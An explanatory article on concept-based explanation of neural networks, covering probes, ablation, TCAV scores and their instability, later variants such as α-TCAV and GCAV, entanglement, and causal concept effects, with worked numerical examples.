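# Linking concepts to model behaviour: class-concept relations, node-concept association and concept visualisation

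## What does it mean to link a concept to a model's behaviour?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. It describes a neural network in terms a person can name, such as "stripes" or "beak", whereas most other methods score individual pixels or words. Pixel scores can show which part of a photograph counted towards an answer, but if they highlight the area around a bird's head, a reader still can't tell whether the shape of the beak, the colour of the face or the sky behind it mattered. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed work published between 2017 and July 2023 and found that such explanations link concepts to three things: an output class, a hidden part of the network, and the input.

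### Inside a small bird classifier

A network that classifies photographs as "parrot", "albatross" or "sparrow" receives each photograph as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A series of layers transforms these numbers, each layer computing a new set from the one before. One element of a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) is a unit, and the number it outputs for a given photograph is its activation. In a convolutional network, the most common design in this literature, a unit is a filter that slides over the photograph and produces one activation per position, so its output is a coarse map. Authors also use "neuron", "node" or "filter" for much the same thing; *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) treats units and filters as neurons in a broader sense.

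The final layer gives each class a score, called its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm uses many photographs labelled by species to adjust the network's weights, the multipliers inside each layer, so that the right class scores higher. The labels name only the species and don't identify parts such as the beak.

Suppose the last hidden layer has three units, with activations a₁ = 2.0, a₂ = 0.5 and a₃ = 1.0 for one photograph, and the network computes

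parrot logit = 1.5·a₁ + 0·a₂ − 0.5·a₃ = 2.5.

The gradient of the logit with respect to a₁ is the rate at which the logit changes when a₁ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Here it is 1.5. Ablation switches a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and compares the output before and after. Ablating a₁ lowers the logit by 3.0, to −0.5. This drop equals the gradient times the activation because the last step is a weighted sum. For units in earlier layers, the two methods can give different results, because the later layers are nonlinear and a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while ablation makes a large one.

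In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated units in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Setting four of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero cut its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Those four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the twenty units most important for this task cut the accuracy to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already used the drop in a single class's accuracy to measure what a unit contributes.

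### What counts as a concept

Researchers define "concept" in different ways. According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, the word most commonly means a notion that natural language can describe ("ear", "fluffy", "fluffy ear"), while some authors mean a meaningful region of an image and others a predicate in logic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a broader definition that includes any reusable unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts, even if no human description fits it. The computer-vision survey also cites Poeta and colleagues, whose definition requires a concept to be important to the model's decision. That requirement is unhelpful because an explanation has to establish whether the concept matters to the decision. A more neutral definition is an attribute or abstraction that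 a person can understand, whether someone names it in advance, a method finds it or an example shows it, and whether or not the network uses it.

Poeta and colleagues distinguish four kinds of concept and illustrate them with birds. A symbolic concept is one that people define, such as "beak". The species labels don't cover beaks, so someone has to supply photographs marked as showing a beak or not, which can require up to one label per concept per image. An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of samples that lie close together in the network's activations. A clustering algorithm might find a group of green birds, but it doesn't name the group, so a person has to look at the members and decide what they share.

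A prototype is a training image, or part of one, that represents a typical trait, such as a patch showing a hooked beak. The network has to encode its prototypes in its weights, so only models designed to do this have them. A textual concept is a phrase from a description of the class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". An external language model can write the description, and the classifier receives the phrase as a list of numbers. In the work surveyed, textual concepts also appear only in models designed to use them.

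A symbolic concept has a fixed name but may not match anything in the network, whereas a cluster is a grouping that comes from the network and may be named wrongly.

### Three links, one parrot

A class-concept relation describes how a concept relates to an output class. It can be a number, such as the importance of "beak" for "parrot", or a logic rule. The survey gives the example Beak → Parrot, which means that the network classified the image as a parrot because a beak is present. Sparrows also have beaks, so "hooked beak" would be a better concept for this example.

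A node-concept association assigns a concept to a hidden unit. In the parrot example, a unit has learned to detect beaks because beaks help identify birds, and an analyst discovers this by checking which units activate most on pictures of beaks. An expert can also choose a unit in advance and train the network so that this unit represents "beak".

A concept visualisation shows the parts of the input that best express a concept. For a symbolic concept such as "beak", it resembles a saliency map, which is a heatmap of how much each part of one input contributed to one output. For a prototype, it shows the hooked-beak patch beside the region of the new photograph that the network matched to it. Without this visualisation, nobody could tell which trait the prototype had captured.

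One of these links can hold without the others. In the arithmetic above, a₂ might respond perfectly to beaks, so it would be correct to associate that unit with "beak", even though its weight in the parrot logit is zero.

### Explaining a finished model or building the concepts in

Post hoc methods explain a model that is already trained without changing it, so its accuracy does not suffer. For example, an analyst can run beak photographs through somebody else's bird classifier and study the activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space that separate examples of a concept from other inputs. The paper emphasised that the concept need not be known at training time, because a set of examples can specify it afterwards. Poeta and colleagues tabulate sixteen post hoc methods, all of which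 explain classifiers and thirteen of which work on images. Only one, for networks that process graphs such as molecules, supplies all three links.

A model trained without the analyst's concepts may not use them. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions. An expert can change a predicted concept, such as "hooked beak" from yes to no, and see whether the model still predicts "parrot". But such a model has to be trained for the purpose, usually with concept labels, and the simpler designs lose some accuracy.

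An ordinary network learns a lot about concepts even without such training. In a comparison reported by Poeta and colleagues, which used 11,788 bird photographs with labelled attributes, simple classifiers identified the attributes from an ordinary network's activations with 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network trained to predict them. Poeta and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network had learnt many of the concepts, though post hoc analysis cannot guarantee that a network will have learnt them. The 91% accuracy is good evidence that the activations contain information about the attributes, but it is not evidence that the network uses this information to predict species.

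### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The network recognised the parrot by its beak" might rest on any of four findings, each with its own test.

1. Readability: the activations reveal the concept. A simple classifier, called a probe, can tell from a layer's activations whether the photograph shows a hooked beak.
2. Response: a unit responds to the concept. Its activation is high when a hooked beak is in view and low otherwise.
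3. Sensitivity: the output is sensitive to the concept inside the network. Changing the activations that represent the hooked beak, by a slight push or by ablation, changes the parrot logit.
4. Input dependence: the output changes when the concept changes in the input. Someone replaces the hooked beak with a straight one, leaves the rest of the photograph alone, and the parrot logit moves.

A typical probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. High accuracy means that h contains the information. But later layers may not use it, as Barez and colleagues point out, and the probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the concept. They recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control. If it does nearly as well there, its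 success reflects the probe's capacity more than the network. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

Response is a property of a single unit. A concept can be readable from a model even if no unit responds to it, because the information can be spread over many units, none of which follows the concept closely. Bau and colleagues did find a responsive unit in a scene classifier. It had learned to detect aeroplanes, although the training labels included only places such as "airfield" and "hangar". On a separate set of images, a threshold on the unit's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Barez and colleagues would say that a neuron corresponds to "blue" only if it responds cleanly to blue things and manipulating it also shifts the output towards or away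 from them.

Most people who hear "parrot because of the beak" will understand it as input dependence. They expect that a different beak would have meant a different answer. Many explanations rest on one of the weaker findings, and a small change to the bird classifier is enough to separate them. Let g be the activation of a unit that detects green plumage and b that of a unit that detects hooked beaks, each 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Every parrot in the training photographs was green, and the network has settled on

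parrot logit = 2g − 1.

The beak unit, b, is in the same layer. It is a by-product of earlier processing and has a weight of zero. A probe for "hooked beak" will be perfectly accurate because it can copy b. If we edit a photograph of a green parrot so that the beak is straight, b falls from 1 to 0 but the logit stays at 1. If we make the bird grey instead, the logit drops to −1. The hooked beak can therefore be read from the layer, and a unit responds to it, but it doesn't affect the model's answer.

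Sensitivity can be misleading in this same network. Suppose the analyst's examples of hooked beaks are all green parrots and the contrasting examples are all brown sparrows. The direction that separates the two groups may then be an equal mixture of g and b, or (1, 1)/√2 as a unit vector. The gradient of the parrot logit is (2, 0), and its component along this "hooked beak" direction is 2/√2, about 1.4. The logit therefore looks sensitive to hooked beaks, although all the sensitivity comes from the green.

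Trained networks carry information that doesn't help with their task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify the images by one of the three. Linear probes could still recover the other two from the upper layers better than chance, although training had partly suppressed them. Colour, for example, could not have helped a network classify shapes, because it was unrelated to the labels. Probes even recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional stage of untrained networks, so being able to read a concept from a network's activations is weak evidence by itself that the network uses it.

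Within one model, a concept can also be easy to read from activations that don't affect the output and hard to read from activations that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple black shapes. This type of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each. They copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, but copying those activations no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying activations could change the prediction. The study used one model and synthetic images, with 20 pairs in the copying experiments, and Huang and Chang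 call their account of the mechanism preliminary, but it is still a clear example of a network using activations from which a probe reads little.

Two recent papers find a similar gap in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features that both a probe and the model relied on flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two small models, the features behind a probe's score were largely different from those that drove the generated text.

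Negative results can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that if removing a piece of information from the activations leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have been using it, because a second copy or another route can take over. Suppose two units, b₁ and b₂, each output 1 for a hooked beak and 0 otherwise, and the parrot logit is 2·max(b₁, b₂) − 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves the logit at 1, while straightening the beak in the photograph silences both and lowers it to −1. Editing the input avoids this problem if the edit is clean, but a smudge left where the beak was can itself change the logit.

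## How is a concept's importance to a class measured?

The best-known way to measure a class-concept relation is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which computes how sensitive a class's logit is to a concept inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced these vectors for TCAV. Showing that the logit depends on the concept in the input requires a separate, causal test.

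### From example photographs to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much "striped" matters when a network recognises zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. If the layer is convolutional, with c units that each produce a w × h map, the analyst joins the maps end to end to get one list of w × h × c numbers for each photograph.

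The next step is to train a linear classifier to tell the striped lists from the random ones. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%.

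For each photograph x of a zebra, the analyst then computes the gradient of the zebra logit h with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with the CAV, v:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v.

The sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations for photograph x move in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

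This example uses four zebra photographs and a layer with two units. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for the first photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The last column repeats the calculation for a CAV turned by about 7 degrees.

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.5, 0.866) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
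| (1, −2) | −1.00 | −1.23 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| (3, −2) | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the first CAV, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra, a score near 0 usually means that it lowers the logit, and a score near 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

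Only the sign of each sensitivity affects the score. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.01 for all four photographs would score 1.00, while one with sensitivities of 5, 5, 5 and −0.01 would score 0.75, although it moves the logit far more. A concept with no effect on the logit would have sensitivities of exactly zero and score 0, the same as one that lowers the logit every time. TCAV therefore measures how consistently a concept raises the class's logit, which is only part of what most people mean by importance.

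Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even two random ones, so the method includes a check against meaningless directions. The analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random photographs each time, then uses a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Passing the test shows that a concept's effect is repeatable, but with that many runs the effect can be very small. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, their average has a standard error of 0.15/√500, or about 0.007, so an average of 0.52 would pass.

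Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. To compare related concepts directly, researchers can train the classifier to separate one concept from the others instead of from random photographs. For example, training it to separate stripes from dots and meshes gives a relative CAV. Many of the paper's experiments used relative CAVs.

### The first results

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reported scores for two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. "Striped" was the most important of the textures tested for zebras. "Dotted" also scored high for zebras in one layer, but it failed the significance test. The scores also confirmed that red matters for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to rank "arms" above the other concepts for dumbbells. The networks were also sensitive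 to concepts absent from their class labels. "Female" was highly relevant to aprons, and a concept for one race was highly relevant to ping-pong balls.

Most of these results are plausible because they confirmed what people already expected or suspected, but a method that only reproduced common associations would have found many of them too. A controlled experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a written caption in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the object.

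The TCAV scores agreed closely with this test. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the object, however noisy the captions were. For cucumbers, they relied on the object more as the captions became less reliable, and its score rose too. The experiment was small and used artificial data, but it compared the scores with something close to a known answer. The researchers also asked people to judge the same networks from saliency maps.

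The medical application was diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight. A network graded retinal photographs from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced), and the researchers tested concepts that doctors use in diagnosis. For grade 4, the relevant signs scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more common at grade 2 also scored fairly high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight. The scores suggest why the network made this error, but the researchers report no attempt to correct the network and see whether the error went away.

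### A stable vector can give an unstable score

In the table, turning the CAV by about 7 degrees lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50. The fourth photograph's sensitivity falls from 0.20 to −0.23, and because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, this photograph no longer counts towards it. An analyst who would have reported that stripes favour "zebra" would now report no consistent effect.

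A different batch of random photographs can turn the CAV in this way. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) held the concept photographs fixed and let the number N of random photographs grow. They proved under mild conditions that the variance of the CAV, summed over its components, falls in proportion to 1/N. The variance of any one photograph's sensitivity also falls in proportion to 1/N, because the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's components.

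The score may not settle even if the CAV does. Suppose that, as N grows, the CAV in the example settles on the direction of (2, 3), which lies between the two vectors in the table. The fourth gradient, (3, −2), is at right angles to this direction, since 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. Any CAV estimated from a finite sample will fall slightly to one side of the limit, and the side determines whether the fourth photograph counts toward the score. If both sides are equally likely, the score is 0.75 half the time and 0.50 the other half. Its standard deviation is then 0.125, whether the analyst uses a thousand random photographs or a million. Wenkmann and Garreau call such photographs borderline points. If the limiting sensitivity is close to but not exactly zero, the photograph's contribution eventually settles, but this may take more random photographs than anyone would use.

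Their experiments covered photographs, census records, film reviews and models that combine images with text. They varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value. For texture concepts in one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the CAV's variance fits the curve 7.71/N + 0.10, which falls from 0.87 at N = 10 to 0.13 at N = 300. The score's fitted standard deviation levels off at about 0.04. In one layer of a language model that judges film reviews, with groups of adjectives as concepts, it levels off at 0.15. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two concepts.

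In Wenkmann and Garreau's own fits, the decline in variance depends heavily on the kind of classifier, although they describe the 1/N decline as universal. With a linear support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, the curve for the same ResNet-50 layer is 3.01/N + 0.49, so going from 10 random photographs to 300 lowers the variance only from 0.79 to 0.50. The fit closest to a pure 1/N decline, 7.24/N + 0.01, is for a CAV computed without a classifier, as the average activation of the concept photographs minus that of the random ones.

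This difference of means can also point in a more sensible direction than a classifier's CAV. Suppose one unit outputs c + d, where c is the strength of the concept and d is an unrelated disturbance, and a second unit outputs d alone. A classifier separates the concept best by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its CAV is (1, −1)/√2. The difference of means is (1, 0), because d has the same average in both sets. If the class logit depends only on the second unit, with gradient (0, 1), the classifier's CAV gives a sensitivity of −0.71 even though the concept has no effect on the logit, while the difference of means correctly gives zero. In the experiments of Wenkmann and Garreau, the methods mostly produced similar vectors, so the gap may often be small in practice.

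Their advice depends on what the analyst needs. Someone who will use the vector, for example to steer a model's output, should use the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. Someone who needs the score should divide the random examples into several batches, compute a CAV and a score from each, and average the scores. Averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s, even when borderline points prevent it from falling in any other way.

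### Replacing the vote with a sliding scale

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by changing the vote, which jumps from 0 to 1 as a sensitivity crosses zero. It replaces the vote with Φ(α·S(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α reproduces ordinary TCAV, while an α close to zero gives every photograph a value near 0.5.

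At α = 1, the four photographs in the table contribute 0.66, 0.16, 0.76 and 0.58 with the first CAV, for an average of 0.54. With the turned CAV, the fourth contributes 0.41 and the average is 0.46. Turning the CAV changes this score by only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary score.

Part of this steadiness comes from blurring the answer. A score of 0.54 looks almost neutral, although three of the four photographs lean the same way, and nothing in the example justifies α = 1 over any other value. Schnoor and colleagues therefore tie the steepness to the uncertainty of each sensitivity. Let τ(x) be the standard deviation that S(x) would show if the analyst drew the example photographs again and again. Each photograph then contributes Φ(κ·S(x)/τ(x)), and they derive two useful values of κ:

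- With κ = 1, the contribution is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. This assumes normally distributed errors and no prior opinion about the sensitivity.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s batches, and its variance is no larger.

In the first setting, if each component of the CAV has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, then τ is 0.1 times the length of the gradient, or 0.07 for the third photograph and 0.36 for the fourth. The third photograph's sensitivity of 0.70 is about ten times its error, so it counts as 1.00, while the fourth counts as 0.71. The score is 0.67 with the first CAV and 0.50 with the turned one. This change of 0.17 is smaller than for ordinary TCAV but twice as large as at α = 1, because the calibrated curve is steeper.

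Calibration doesn't remove the instability of borderline photographs. When the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the contribution at κ = 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst collects. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for an all-or-nothing vote. Fixing α in advance makes the variance shrink to zero as the sample grows, but the contribution is then no longer a probability.

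The two papers differ on how to use a fixed supply of examples. One advises averaging over batches, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend estimating one CAV from all the examples and smoothing the score. They object that each smaller sample gives a noisier CAV, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If a photograph's true sensitivity is twice the standard error of the full-sample CAV, that CAV gets the sign right 98% of the time. With ten batches, each CAV has an error √10 times as large and gets the sign right only 74% of the time, so the average vote for this photograph tends towards 0.74. Averaging therefore reduces the variance but makes the concept look more neutral than it is.

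They tested the alternatives on a collection of bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and samples of 40, 160 and 400 examples, with 250 fresh draws in each setting. Ordinary TCAV from a single CAV was always the most variable. The smoothed score with κ = 1/√(s − 1) was the least variable and stayed close to the average over five batches. Smoothing hardly altered the ranking of the concepts, so it adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which concept comes first. For reporting the size of a score, the single smoothed CAV looks like the better use of a fixed number of examples, though the experiment used only one dataset. The smoothed score's guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the true spread of the CAV, which in practice must be estimated. Averaging over batches is cruder but needs no such estimate.

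Neither method makes up for a shortage of concept photographs. Schnoor and colleagues show that the covariance of a difference-of-means CAV is Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of random and concept photographs and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations within each set. Adding random photographs shrinks only the first term. If each set starts with 50 photographs and the two covariances are equal, adding random photographs cannot reduce the variance by more than half. Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N result omits the second term because they treat the concept photographs as fixed.

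### What the vector picks up besides the concept

Even a perfectly stable CAV may not represent what its label suggests. One complication is the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs of two layers consistent if, for every input, adding the first CAV to the earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. Nonlinear steps between layers make this hard to satisfy. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the later activation by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the later activation at zero, so no single vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects.

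The scores also differ between layers. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) computed them across the layers of GoogLeNet. For zebras, "striped" averaged 0.78 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and "dotted" averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.22. In one layer, all the concepts they tested for zebras scored high, so an analyst using only that layer could not have told which of them mattered.

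Their remedy is to merge the CAVs of all layers into a single global vector. For each layer, a small network compresses the CAV to a common length. A second network learns to bring CAVs of the same concept from different layers close together and to keep them apart from CAVs made from two random sets. A third network combines them into the global vector, which the analyst translates back into each layer to compute a score there. This cut the standard deviation for "striped" from 0.19 to 0.04 and for "dotted" from 0.22 to 0.02.

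However, the third network's training penalises variation in the scores across layers. The smaller spread shows that the training worked, but it is poor evidence that the new scores are more accurate. Some of the variation may also be informative. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, stripes affected the zebra class in earlier layers, while the influence of race on the ping-pong ball class grew towards the output. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers, which shows such differences.

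A CAV can also mix its concept with another, as in the parrot example, where hooked beaks and green plumage always appeared together. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. They define the CAV for "striped" as entangled with "red" if images that show red always lie further along the CAV than images that don't. The score for "striped" then includes the network's response to red, and a reader can't tell this from the score alone. They built Elements to study entanglement where the correct answer is known. It is a set of artificial images in which a researcher controls the colour, shape, texture and position of every object and decides which properties occur together.

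They check for entanglement by comparing the CAVs of different concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and looking for similarities that the concepts' meanings don't explain. When they applied their recommendations to a published analysis of skin-cancer diagnosis, they found entangled concepts had made the explanations impossible to interpret. A simpler check is to sort photographs by their similarity to a CAV. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, sorting striped images by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO" put pinstripes at the top, which suggests that the CAV had partly learnt to detect business clothes.

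The bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues shows how easily entanglement arises in ordinary data. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV built from all birds with the attribute and all birds without it partly encodes species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The share of photographs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two vectors. Smoothing can't correct this because it deals with random error, and here the first vector estimates the wrong quantity.

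A CAV can also encode position, because laying a layer's maps end to end preserves where each activation came from. Suppose a layer has one unit whose map has two positions, left and right. If every striped example has its stripes on the left, the CAV will be close to (1, 0), and the score will measure only the response to stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues use this weakness as a test. They build one CAV from examples with the concept on the left and another from examples with it on the right, then compare the class's sensitivity to each. Similar sensitivities suggest that the network treats the concept the same way in both places.

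### Choosing the example photographs, or tampering with them

Two analysts who collect different pictures of the same concept may obtain very different CAVs. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) reports low cosine similarities between CAVs for the same concept from different probe datasets. Even very similar CAVs can give different scores. The two in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.993, but their scores differ by 0.25. A CAV with a similarity of 0.5 to the first would lie 60 degrees away from it, and the score for the four photographs would be either 0.25 or 1.00, depending on the direction of the rotation.

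The choice of negative examples also matters. In the skin-cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues found that it could substantially change what the CAV meant. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of photographs, as it did with the green parrots and brown sparrows. The repeated runs in TCAV's significance test offer little protection against this, because each run draws its negative examples from the same pool of random photographs.

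Someone who controls the concept photographs can manipulate the score. He et al. used Brown and Kvinge's attack to alter pictures of dotted textures so that their activations in one layer of GoogLeNet moved closer to those of striped textures. The score of "dotted" for zebras in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network and the zebra photographs stayed the same. With the merged vector, the score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49.

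The advantage was smaller across all layers, where the average rose from 0.46 to 0.75 for ordinary TCAV and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the merged vector. The test covered only one concept, one class and an attack on a single layer. It clearly shows that ordinary TCAV can be manipulated, but an attacker who knew about the merging could target several layers at once.

If someone instead manipulates the image being classified, the concept scores may show signs of it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes an image of almost pure noise that the researchers altered until a network classified it as a zebra. Its concept scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras. The paper suggests that unusual scores could warn of such manipulation, but concedes that this might not be enough for a defence.

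### When a flat boundary cannot separate the concept

Later methods have changed almost every part of TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau list versions that work on video, find concepts automatically, or explain the classification of a single image. A more basic change is to the assumption behind every CAV that a flat boundary can separate examples of the concept from everything else.

Suppose a unit's activation is near −2 for horizontal stripes, near +2 for vertical stripes and near 0 for photographs without stripes. The activation gives plenty of information about stripes, but no single threshold separates striped photographs from the others. If there are equal numbers of horizontally and vertically striped photographs, the difference between the mean activations for striped and unstriped photographs is close to zero, and its sign depends on sampling chance.

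Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed concept activation regions to deal with such cases. Wenkmann and Garreau explain that the method uses a kernel support vector machine, which classifies an activation by its similarity to the examples and can therefore draw a curved boundary. In the stripes example, the concept would occupy two separate regions, one around −2 and one around +2. The result is harder to summarise, because a curved boundary has no single direction that could serve as the CAV for every photograph. The method is also slower, because its computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples, whereas the time for CAVs grows in direct proportion.

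Regions became more stable with larger samples, much as vectors did. In the census experiment, where Wenkmann and Garreau used "male" and "female" as concepts in a model that predicts income, the fitted variance of the region-based scores levelled off between practically zero and 0.005, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for CAVs from a linear support vector machine and up to 0.02 for the difference of means. Regions can give more repeatable scores, but a badly chosen probe dataset affects them as much as it does vectors, because a flexible boundary will follow any difference between the two sets of examples, even one unrelated to the concept.

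## Does the class depend on the concept, or only go along with it?

A class score can be higher when a concept is present even if the network does not use that concept. Suppose a network scores a class as 2a, where a is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not. A second concept, b, does not affect the score. Each concept appears in half the inputs, and the two agree (both present or both absent) in 90% of them. Of the inputs with b, 90% also contain a, so their average score is 1.8. Of the inputs without b, only 10% contain a, so their average score is 0.2. Inputs with b therefore score 1.6 higher on average, but adding or removing b without changing a does not change the score.

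Here b seems to affect the score because it usually occurs with a, which does affect it. Statisticians call this confounding. A concept activation vector can be confounded in the same way, as happened with the green parrots. If the layer's activations are (a, b), the difference of means for b, scaled to length one, is (0.625, 0.781). The measured sensitivity to b is then 1.25 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum.

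### Changing the concept and nothing else

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring what happens when somebody changes the concept. For a concept C and a classifier f that receives an image I, they define

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means setting the concept to "present" in every image, rather than selecting the images that already contain it. In the example, setting b to 1 everywhere leaves a present in half the inputs, so the average score is 1.0. Setting b to 0 everywhere also gives 1.0, so the effect of b is zero. The effect of a is 2 − 0 = 2.

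The definition assumes that a concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails for mutually exclusive concepts. It is also unclear what to hold fixed when one concept causes another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) explains a face classifier with a causal model in which making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so the effect of "young" includes any effect they have. If b caused a in the same way, and adding b raised the share of inputs with a from 10% to 90%, the effect of b would be 1.6 instead of zero. A causal effect is hard to interpret without knowing which other concepts were free to change.

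Goyal and colleagues first used artificial images of a single bar. The class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour, which they could change exactly. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation misled TCAV. Another possible reason is that the score ignores the size of a sensitivity, which here may have been too small to alter any prediction.

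For images that nobody can edit so cleanly, they trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and generates an image from a code, a class label and a concept label. One method draws a random code and generates two images from it, one with the concept and one without. The other encodes a real image, generates a counterpart with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's output on the two.

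The table gives some of their results for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers that they pasted an object into. The percentages show how common the concept was in each class. "Plain difference" is the average output with the concept minus the average without it, the quantity that came to 1.6 above.

| Concept | Share in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited originals | Plain difference | TCAV score |
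|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Generated pairs come close to the true effect in every row, while the plain difference is always too large. TCAV scores give a share of images, whereas the other columns give a change in output, so the TCAV score of 1.00 can't be read as an overestimate of the true effect of 0.58. The first row is stronger evidence against TCAV, because its score of 0.76 is well above 0.5, the neutral value for a concept with no effect.

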